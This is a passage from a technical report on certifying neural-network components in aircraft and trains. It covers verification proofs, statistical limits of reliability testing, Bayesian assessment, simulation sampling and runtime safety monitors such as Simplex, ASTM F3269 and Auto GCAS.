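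*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the larger tables exactly, without a neural network. It turns each table into a chain of yes-or-no questions about the situation and merges all branches that lead to the same answers. This reduces each of the five ACAS Xu tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, with the same advisory at every grid point. The compressed tables make a neural network hard to justify for encounters with one other aircraft, but they can't yet replace the originals completely because they leave out the scores ACAS Xu needs when several aircraft are nearby.

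### What a proof leaves out

As with conventional software, a proof can't show that the specification is right. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties on the tables themselves, and four properties failed on at least one table. Either the tables give some bad advisories or the properties are wrong, and a verifier can't determine which.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Two of the four properties concern scores, which the compressed tables don't contain, so Boniol and colleagues must have checked a different version of those properties. Katz and colleagues had tested the other two on only one network each, and both properties hold on some tables and fail on others. The "weak left" property, which a network violated in 2017, holds on the relevant table, so in that case the error was in the network.

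Boniol and colleagues also found that five of the prototype networks matched the tables in only 57–70% of the situations that call for a turn, far below the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported for their network. The two groups' tables have different numbers of grid points, so some of the mismatch may come from comparing the networks with tables they weren't trained on. It would be worth settling this before using either figure to judge how well networks can compress ACAS Xu.

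The proof also doesn't cover the sensors. A verifier can prove that a network always advises a turn when another aircraft is close and straight ahead, but if the sensors wrongly place that aircraft ten miles away, the network can output "clear of conflict" without violating the property. MCAS was also vulnerable to wrong sensor data. Engineers can verify a wider region of inputs to allow for ordinary measurement error, but not for a sensor that could report anything.

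Rounding causes a subtler problem, because most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but the aircraft's computer rounds every step, and the verifier may round too. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error in Reluplex but couldn't guarantee that it never affected an answer. Ladner and colleagues point out that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid or invalid depending on which software runs the network. The PyRAT verifier allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Otherwise, engineers can prove a slightly stricter limit than they need, which leaves a margin for the installation changes described earlier. They normally check that margin with test samples, so the combined argument is no longer a complete proof.

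### Why camera networks are harder

The collision avoidance table gives the right advisory for every grid point, so engineers can check a network's output at each one. No such table exists for a network that takes camera images as input. Even an image of 52 by 52 pixels in three colours has 8,112 values, and nobody could list the right answer for every combination of them.

Most researchers therefore prove a narrower property. They take an image that the network classifies correctly and prove that its answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The table shows results for networks specially trained to make such proofs easier.

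| Images | Largest change per pixel, on a scale of 255 | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Networks trained to allow for larger changes classify fewer unaltered images correctly. Even the largest change in the table is slight, and it doesn't include snow on the lens or a mast in front of a person. The proof also applies only to images near the ones that engineers chose, so it doesn't help with a scene that nobody collected.

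Other competition problems are closer to what a vehicle needs. In one, which uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels, the task is to determine whether at least one box still identifies the object after any small change to the pixels. This suits a train better than requiring the same output everywhere, because the brakes need only one correct detection. In another, the camera can move, which changes many pixels together in a realistic way. However, the movements are only about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, and a train's vibration would probably exceed both.

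The most useful attempts to verify camera-based networks replace the camera with a second network that generates images. For an aircraft on a taxiway, this generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces the image the camera would see. The steering network then processes that image. The two networks combined have four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so a verifier can cover every combination of inputs within a stated range. Engineers can also state safety requirements in terms of the aircraft's position rather than pixels.

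A similar set of problems uses generated pictures of a vehicle at a known distance, and the verifier must determine whether a network's estimate of that distance stays within a permitted range. The two best verifiers solved 20 of the 21 problems. They proved that the estimate stayed within the range in eight and found counterexamples in the other 12.

These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so if it never produces a snow-covered sign, they don't cover that case. To use this method for a train, engineers would need a generator that could produce images of people 240 metres away in all the weather and light of the operational design domain. They would also need to show by testing that its images resembled real ones closely enough.

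## Testing, and how much reliability it can demonstrate

A proof covers only what engineers put into the model, so they still have to test the finished system. Testing can reveal problems with sensors, timing and unstated assumptions. However, the amount of testing needed rises in proportion to the reliability claimed, and no developer could finish the testing for the strictest targets before approval.

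### How long a system must run without failing

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt).

To claim a rate below λ with 95% confidence, testers need a test so long that a system failing at λ would get through it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives

t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

Demonstrating the one-in-a-billion target would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log 30 million hours a year and need 100 years. All the world's jets together fly more than 75 million hours a year (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025), so even they would need about 40 years, and they would be carrying passengers throughout.

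A single failure raises the multiplier from 3.0 to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3. With one failure, the fleet of 10,000 would need 158 years instead of 100. The Qantas accident was the only event of its kind in 28 million flight hours. As a simple average, that rate met the certification guidance, but with 95% confidence the record shows only that the rate is below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is slightly worse than the 10⁻⁷ limit for a hazardous failure.

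These figures apply only if nobody changes the software. If developers fix the fault that caused the failure, they have a new program, and strictly the count starts again at zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards.

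### Two arguments against relying on tests

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could never validate such low failure rates for conventional software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Demonstrating the rate with 95% confidence would take about three times as long.

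Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to project how reliability would improve if developers fixed faults as they appeared. One program failed on 98% of inputs after developers had removed one fault, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

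Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each repair improves reliability less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Combining several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem, because developers would have to show that the versions rarely fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. If developers then assumed that the versions failed independently, they would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times lower than the true rate.

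Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no other information should expect from software that has run for t₀ hours without failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could confirm an extremely low failure rate until the system had been in service for a very long time. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reject the figures of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that others had attributed to them, and say the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

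### Evidence from development and proof

Tests aren't the only evidence of reliability. Careful development, proofs and a supplier's past successes also make a low failure rate more believable, but it's hard to decide how much they add.

A development method's past successes are limited evidence that its next product will meet its reliability target. If the method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and similarity between software projects is hard to measure.

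Proof can demonstrate higher reliability than testing, but Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false. They suggest treating good development and proof as evidence that the software has no faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. An assessor who is 90% confident that the software has no faults can claim at least a 90% chance that it will never fail, however long the fleet flies. That is useful for a system with a long life, although it leaves a one-in-ten chance that the software has a fault that causes failures at an unknown rate.

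### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines what an assessor believed before the test with the test results. It normally requires a full probability distribution for the failure rate, and when the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of that distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate meets our design goal". The assessor then uses the least favourable distribution that fits the statement.

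*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars, which rely on learned components. The aim is 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile, the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013. The design goal is a rate 100 times lower, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets it.

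Call the claimed limit p, the design goal ε and the initial confidence θ. In the least favourable case, a good car only just meets the goal and a bad one only just exceeds the limit, which makes the two hardest to tell apart. After n miles without a fatality, the confidence is

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

It is easier to follow as odds. The assessor starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the car, and 95% confidence means 19 to 1. The test therefore has to multiply the odds by 19/9, which takes

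n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) = 0.747/(1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

The table compares this with the standard calculation, which leaves out prior belief, and with the case of an assessor who starts out only 10% confident. The last two columns apply the same method to an aircraft system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a design goal of 10⁻¹¹.

| Confidence before testing | Car: miles without a fatality | Aircraft: hours without a failure | Years for 10,000 aircraft |
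|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 275 million | 3.0 billion | 100 |
| 90% | 69 million | 0.75 billion | 25 |
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 billion | 173 |

Strong prior belief cuts the testing by three-quarters, to 25 years, which is still far too long to wait for approval. The aircraft's assessor would also need a reason to be 90% confident in a rate of 10⁻¹¹ before the test began. An assessor who started at 95% would need no test, and the conclusion would rest entirely on the earlier evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem with no learned component, because engineers could verify such a subsystem in the usual ways.

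A failure also weakens the case for reliability more under this method. After one fatality, the car would need 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, compared with 1.15 billion in a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. The type of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analyse a monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor might almost never make one of these two types of mistake, a single mistake of that type can reduce confidence to zero, and no later run of successes restores it.

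### Experience from earlier versions

Most new systems are revisions of old ones, so developers want to count the old version's operating hours as evidence that the new one is reliable. Zhao and colleagues calculated when they can do so. Suppose the old car has driven the 69 million miles in the example above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

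The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch. The calculation assumes 90% confidence that the old car meets its design goal, but only a weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse than the old. Old mileage is therefore most useful when developers can show that a change was harmless, which they can do more convincingly for a small change to conventional software than for a retrained network.

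### Simulation and rare-event sampling

In 1993, Butler and Finelli thought that developers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a system. Today, 1,000 computers, each simulating a system at 1,000 times real speed, would complete three billion hours of simulated operation in about four months. Programs that process realistic camera images would run much more slowly, so testers also try to make each test more informative.

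One method is importance sampling, in which testers simulate difficult conditions more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in service and q(x) its probability in the test. If f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate from n runs is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose it snows during one landing in 1,000, but testers put snow in half of their 1,000 simulated landings. Each failure in snow then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. If 50 of the 500 snowy landings fail and none of the clear ones do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000 landings. With ordinary sampling, testers would need about 10,000 runs to find one failure.

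The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the testers guessed where failures occur. By the rule of three, 500 landings in clear weather without a failure show only that the failure rate in those conditions is below 0.6%, which is 60 times the estimate. Testers would need many more landings in clear weather, or another reason to believe that such landings are safe.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used an algorithm to choose test cases. They tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, using pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane. They varied the approach angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. After each batch of runs, a statistical model predicted at which angles and distances the network would fail. The algorithm then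 chose new runs where the model was uncertain, along the boundary between success and failure, and among the likely failures.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Simulator runs | 999 |
| Failures found | 571 |
| Failures expected from ordinary sampling | About 6 |
| Estimated probability of missing the runway | 0.58% |

The statistical model produced the estimate by predicting success or failure across a fine grid of angles and distances and weighting each point by how often it should occur. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs, which is good evidence that the method finds failures efficiently. The runway detector failed about once in 170 images, so the result doesn't show that the method works for failure rates of one in a billion.

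### Realism and the frequency of conditions

Simulation can provide more test hours, but it creates two new problems. The simulator may leave out whatever causes failures in service, and the testers may be wrong about how often each condition occurs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that faster computers make doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that checks each answer, relatively more important. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator cannot reproduce the dangerous failures, running it longer won't reduce that chance.

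Moss and colleagues varied only two quantities, so their figure doesn't show how the runway detector performs in different weather, at different times of day or at different airports. They suggest checking the simulator by flying some of the safer test points and comparing the results with the simulated ones.

The developers of ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, made a similar check. They flew 279 scripted encounters between aircraft, used the data to correct and validate their simulations, and found several performance problems. A nine-month trial across the United States then showed that the traffic alerts and tracking software still needed changes. Some problems appeared only in real flight, even though ACAS Xa has no learned components.

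Errors in the assumed frequencies are harder to notice, because they don't make any individual run look wrong. In the snow example, if it snowed on one landing in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the failure rate would be about ten times higher, but the simulator results would be the same. For collision avoidance, engineers built their model of encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. There may be no such records for new kinds of aircraft, and Katz, Moss and colleagues say developers then have to rely on expert judgement. That judgement strongly affects whether a system appears to meet a target of 10⁻⁹, because a condition that occurs once in a million flights may contribute most of the risk.

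### Why learned components make testing harder

Retraining can change a network's answer to any image, so developers have less reason to be 99% sure that the new version is no worse, and the old version's test hours may be of little use. Collision avoidance developers already have a milder form of this problem, because they repeat their simulations whenever the logic changes. For ACAS X, they alternated between testing and adjustment for 15 months.

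A learned component's failures also tend to cluster in conditions that were rare in its training data. The calculations above assume that each hour is an independent trial, but hours logged by a thousand trains in the same snowstorm test the system in only one snowstorm. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic, even for a nuclear plant's protection system.

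Salako and Muhammad found that if the assessor has any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence in their monitor first rises as the failure-free run gets longer, then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean that the monitor is reliable, but it may also mean that conditions have stayed easy. Testers should therefore count the separate snowstorms, nights and locations the system has encountered, as well as the hours it has run.

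The third problem comes from using the same test images repeatedly. Suppose a bad network has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If developers try 20 bad networks, each on a fresh set of images, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Testing every version on the same set of images changes the exact figure, but picking the best score still favours networks that did well by chance. Developers can correct for this with a larger test if they choose all the versions in advance. For example, the No Entry sign test of 26,393 images would need about 42,400 to give the same assurance across 100 versions. If developers use each result to design the next version, this correction fails and they need new test images.

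### What a test campaign can support

Testing can support a modest reliability target with little other evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but states that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Demonstrating even the easiest SIL 4 failure rate, 10⁻⁸ per hour, would take 50 metro trains 1,200 years if each ran 5,000 hours a year.

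The table gives the failure rate that each campaign can demonstrate with 95% confidence. It assumes realistic conditions, independent trials, one unchanged version and testers who notice every failure. It also assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and each train runs for 5,000.

| Campaign | Total | Limit with no failures | Limit with one failure | Target met with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
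| A detector on separate approaches to an obstacle | 30,000 approaches | 1 miss in 10,000 | 1 miss in 6,300 | The example requirement for a train's obstacle detector |
| 1 aircraft for a year | 3,000 hours | 10⁻³ per hour | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | Minor |
| 100 aircraft for a year | 300,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Major |
| 50 trains for two years | 500,000 hours | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | The rate for SIL 1 |
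| 1,000 aircraft for ten years | 30 million hours | 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous |
| 10,000 aircraft for 100 years | 3 billion hours | 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic |

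## Catching wrong outputs during operation

Testing before approval can't show that a learned component almost never makes a dangerous mistake, so engineers also try to make its mistakes harmless. They add a runtime monitor, which checks the component during operation and can block or replace its output. If the monitor and the backup behind it are simple enough to verify, the whole system may be safe even though nobody has shown that the component is.

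### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its inventors wanted a safe way to test new controllers and update them while a system was running. The architecture has a complex controller that normally controls the system, a simple verified controller as a backup, and a monitor with a rule for switching between them.

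*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a system that can switch to a backup controller to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor doesn't need to know why the learner is making a mistake, but must brake while a crash is still avoidable. The switching rule is the hardest part to design because it also depends on timing. If it acts too late, the backup can't recover, and if it acts too early, it keeps interrupting a controller that was working well.

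Metros already use the same idea, with automatic train operation (ATO) as the controller, automatic train protection (ATP) as the monitor and the emergency brake as the backup. If a neural network replaced ATO, ATP would still stop a speeding train.

### The latest point at which a monitor can act

Suppose a learned controller is driving a train at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards the end of its movement authority. In the earlier braking example, a train at this speed needed 240 metres to stop. The controller then wrongly accelerates at 1 m/s², and a monitor takes one second to detect the error and cut the power.

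| Stage | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects the problem and cuts the power (1 s) | 20 to 21 m/s | 20.5 m |
| Brakes take hold (2 s) | 21 m/s | 42 m |
| Train brakes at 1 m/s² | 21 to 0 m/s | 220.5 m |
| Total | | 283 m |

The monitor must therefore act at least 283 metres before the limit. If it waited until 240 metres, the train would pass the limit at about 33 km/h. If wet rails reduced the guaranteed braking rate to 0.8 m/s², the distance would rise to 338 metres.

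The monitor also has to detect an obstacle from that far away. If it could confirm a person from at most 240 metres away, a typical distance for a human driver by day, the train could go no faster than about 65 km/h on dry rails.

### ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM set out the aviation version of this design in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says parts of it may suit other aircraft. The table applies the standard's terms to the train.

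| Term in F3269 | Purpose | Train example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job without full safety evidence | Learned driving controller |
| Input manager | Checks that sensor data is valid and consistent | Compares two speed sensors |
| Safety monitor | Decides when to take over | Compares speed with distance left |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output | Replaces the controller's command |
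| Recovery function | Keeps the vehicle safe | Emergency brake |
| Predefined bound | Must never be crossed | End of the authority |
| Trigger threshold | Starts the recovery | 283 metres before the end |

The protection covers only conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work. Designers have to identify these conditions and keep the vehicle within them. They also have to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly between the complex function and the backup.

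Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain that the monitor and recovery function need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise need. If a mistake by the network could be catastrophic, both must meet level A. Developers may then be able to change the network after approval with little recertification, which would be useful for a component that needs retraining.

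### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US Air Force F-16s has the best service record of any system described here that overrides a controller, in this case a pilot who may lose consciousness or become disoriented. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. The system monitors the aircraft's movement relative to the ground. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, performs a fixed manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the manoeuvre as a roll and a pull.

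Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped to develop the system. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life. By either count, it has already saved more people than forecast.

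These counts are good evidence that a simple override can prevent crashes. They leave out needless activations and crashes the system failed to prevent, so they can't establish a success rate or confirm the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents.

The system is designed to intervene very late, because pilots fly low on purpose and an earlier trigger would keep interrupting normal flying. Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision. In its first save, it pulled a pilot out of a steep attack dive "at the very last possible second", according to Air Force Magazine.

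### A badly trained network on the taxiway

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and colleagues apply the same approach to a neural network. The network estimates the position of a runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network.

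| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up changes in position from measured velocity | Normally |
| Conventional computer vision | Detects the painted line by its edges and pattern | If GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Works out movement from measured acceleration | If neither of the others is available |

The system predicts how far from the centreline the aircraft would stop, then commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates. This avoids some needless stops on the runway, where another aircraft may be about to land.

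To test the system, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both demonstrations. The tests show that the design can keep the aircraft safe with an obviously bad network, but Cofer doesn't report how many errors the monitors missed or how many stops were unnecessary.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) studies the same taxiing task but simulates a small wheeled robot instead of an aircraft. It uses conformal prediction to turn the network's single position estimate into a set of possible positions. Developers use sample images to size the set so that it contains the true position with a chosen frequency. A safety shield can then check an action against the whole set. The frequency holds only if images in service resemble the samples,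 and there is no GPS measurement to reveal when they don't. *GUARDIAN* (2026) also simulates taxiing, but it protects against deliberate attacks on the images, not malfunctions.

### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A landing system may have no independent way to measure where the runway is in an image, so its monitor has to judge whether the image or the network's response looks unusual. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried three such monitors on a runway detector:

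- The position monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft is within the range of positions and angles in the operational design domain (ODD).
- The appearance monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, edges and a statistical measure of detail, and rejects values that were extreme in the training images.
- The internal monitor compares numbers from near the end of the network with those it produced during correct detections.

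The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not trained on. The table gives the results, converted to numbers per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Appearance | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Internal | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
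| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

For every 1,000 images, the monitors together caught 97 errors, about half the total, but rejected 408 images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 82 errors. The images they accepted were therefore only slightly more reliable than the images as a whole.

The appearance monitor did better on some deliberately damaged images. For every 1,000 images with medium fog, it caught 199 of the 261 errors but also rejected 587 correct results. With the strongest noise it rejected everything, which was reasonable because the network was wrong on 82% of those images. With a medium blur resembling frosted glass, it caught only 60 of 386 errors, apparently because the blur did not change the four measurements enough.

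Dario and colleagues chose a small detector and simple monitors to illustrate their method, and they counted a box as wrong unless it matched the runway closely. Better monitors should improve on these figures, but they still consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical systems.

### Monitors for the network's own uncertainty

Developers can also train a network to estimate how uncertain it is. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway and estimate the likely error for each. The estimates were fairly accurate on images similar to the training data, but on unfamiliar images the network could be badly wrong and still report high confidence. *GURU* (2026) likewise warns that uncertainty estimates become less reliable when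 conditions change, which is when an independent check is most needed.

Valentin and colleagues therefore added a geometric check, adapted from one that GPS receivers use to find faulty satellite signals. The computer finds the aircraft position and angles that best fit the four corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. The four corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and angles, so the check can detect when the coordinates are inconsistent.

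Let S be the total squared disagreement, with each part divided by its predicted variance. If the network's uncertainty estimates are right, normal errors will push S above a threshold s with probability

P(S > s) = e^(−s/2).

A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 images, or about one every 33 seconds at 30 images a second. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident, and suggest increasing its predicted errors by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the real errors were 20% larger than predicted, S would be 1.44 times as large and the rate would rise to about one in 120, which could mean a false alarm every four seconds.

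The check was tested by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, which produced a clearly larger disagreement than normal images did. This was the only type of error tested, and it was a large one. The check also can't detect errors that are consistent with each other. For example, if the network picked out the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, those corners would fit together perfectly and give the wrong position.

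### A checker that made trains less safe

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) found in railway simulations that a second check can do harm. A neural network had to recognise signals while a train drove through a small shunting yard, and the researchers tried two protections. A safety shield used a map of signal positions and stopped the train if the network detected no signal where there should be one. A conventional checker examined the part of the image containing each detected signal and rejected any detection it couldn't confirm.

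They ran 500 simulations of each set-up. A run counted as safe if no situation arose that could have caused an accident.

| Protection | Distance travelled (model units) | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100% |
| Checker | 221 | 63.2% |
| Map shield | 248 | 82.8% |
| Map shield and checker | 217 | 63.0% |
| Map shield, with checker ignoring stop signals | 247 | 80.4% |

Without the checker, the network kept detecting stop signals that weren't there. The train stopped at the first one, so it was safe only because it hardly moved. The checker removed every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones. When the checker rejected a real stop signal, the train could drive past that signal.

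The shield didn't always prevent this. If a signal changed from proceed to stop, the shield no longer forced the train to stop, because the network had already detected a signal there. Exempting stop signals from the checker removed most of the extra danger.

The percentages don't predict accident rates on a real railway, because the simulation picked images at random from videos and used a poor detector. Other systems could easily have the same design mistake. Rejecting a doubtful output is safe only if the system then acts safely, which it doesn't do if it ignores a stop signal.

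### Why false alarms are a safety problem

Many false alarms, and the needless braking they cause, may be acceptable for the sake of not hitting someone when a train moves at walking speed in a depot, but not on a busy metro.

A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects only one in 100,000 would cause a needless emergency stop on each train about every 2.8 hours. A line with 50 trains would have one about every three minutes. If a person were on the track once in 10,000 train hours, there would be 3,600 false alarms for every real one.

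Emergency braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, and people may climb out of a train that has stopped in a tunnel. Staff also get used to alarms that are nearly always false, such as the 8,000 a week in Washington's control centre, and may switch the monitor off to keep trains running. A perfect monitor that was switched off a tenth of the time would miss about a tenth of the dangerous errors, so one that misses 1% but stays on would be much safer.

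ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable false alarm rate and set the trigger threshold to meet it. One way to do this is to brake only after several rejections in a row. In the train example, waiting another half second would move the latest safe point from 283 to 305 metres. The wait helps with brief glitches, but not with low sun that affects every image for a minute.

### How much of the safety burden a monitor can carry

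Supporters see runtime monitoring as a way around the difficulty of proving that neural networks are safe. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls it the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) more cautiously treats it as a complement to testing and proof, which can't anticipate every situation.

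Monitoring is well justified when a sensor can measure the dangerous state independently. Suppose a learned driving controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the target is at most one accident in a billion hours. The monitor can miss at most one error in a million. If a speed monitor fails once in 100 million hours and a daily test would reveal the failure, the chance that it has already failed when needed is at most about one in four million. That meets the target, provided the monitor's design has no systematic fault. The cause of the controller's error doesn't matter, because the speed measurement doesn't depend on the controller.

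The network still has to be reasonably reliable. If it made a dangerous error every hour, the monitor would have to catch all but one in a billion. ASTM therefore warns designers not to use monitoring as a substitute for a well-designed complex function.

The argument is much weaker for obstacles. The monitor must itself detect a person to catch the network missing one, and detecting people is the problem that engineers needed a neural network to solve. Cofer raises this difficulty when he asks whether a monitor and backup can be simpler to verify than the network. A monitor that missed half the errors, as the three runway monitors together did, would reduce the rate of dangerous errors from one in 1,000 hours to one in 2,000, which is still far above one in a billion.

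Running a different network on the same camera may help, but it can't recover what the camera didn't capture. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an object detector reported nothing for 20 frames while a bicycle lay across the track. The system then prompted a larger vision-language model to ignore the detector and examine the images, and the larger model found the bicycle. Both models would have missed it if snow had covered the lens. The system issued its warning because the detector had found no people or cars, which is also true when the track is clear.

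Some outputs are harder to check than speed but easier to check than obstacle detection. Gruteser and colleagues could get a signal's position from a map, but only the camera could determine whether it showed stop, and the dangerous situations arose from the camera's reading. Metros with radio signalling avoid this problem by sending the movement authority to the train as data. Where no such data exists, as with a person on the track, radar or a laser scanner would give a more independent check than another camera. Engineers would still have to measure how often the camera and the second sensor miss the same person, because heavy snow could affect both.

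### When stopping isn't an option

A train's recovery function is usually simple, because braking works at any speed and doesn't depend on identifying what has gone wrong. An aircraft on the ground can also recover by braking, although Cofer's slow command shows that stopping has risks even there.

An aircraft's recovery function has to keep it flying. Auto GCAS can use a fixed manoeuvre because climbing away from the ground is nearly always right and the pilot takes over again a few seconds later. A learned landing system could abandon the approach and climb, but it can't do that indefinitely. Suppose its monitor raised a false alarm on half of all approaches in fog, and the system abandoned the approach each time. If the alarms were independent, one flight in eight would abandon three approaches in a row. Fog persists from one approach to the next, so the true share could be much higher,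 and these aircraft might run short of fuel.

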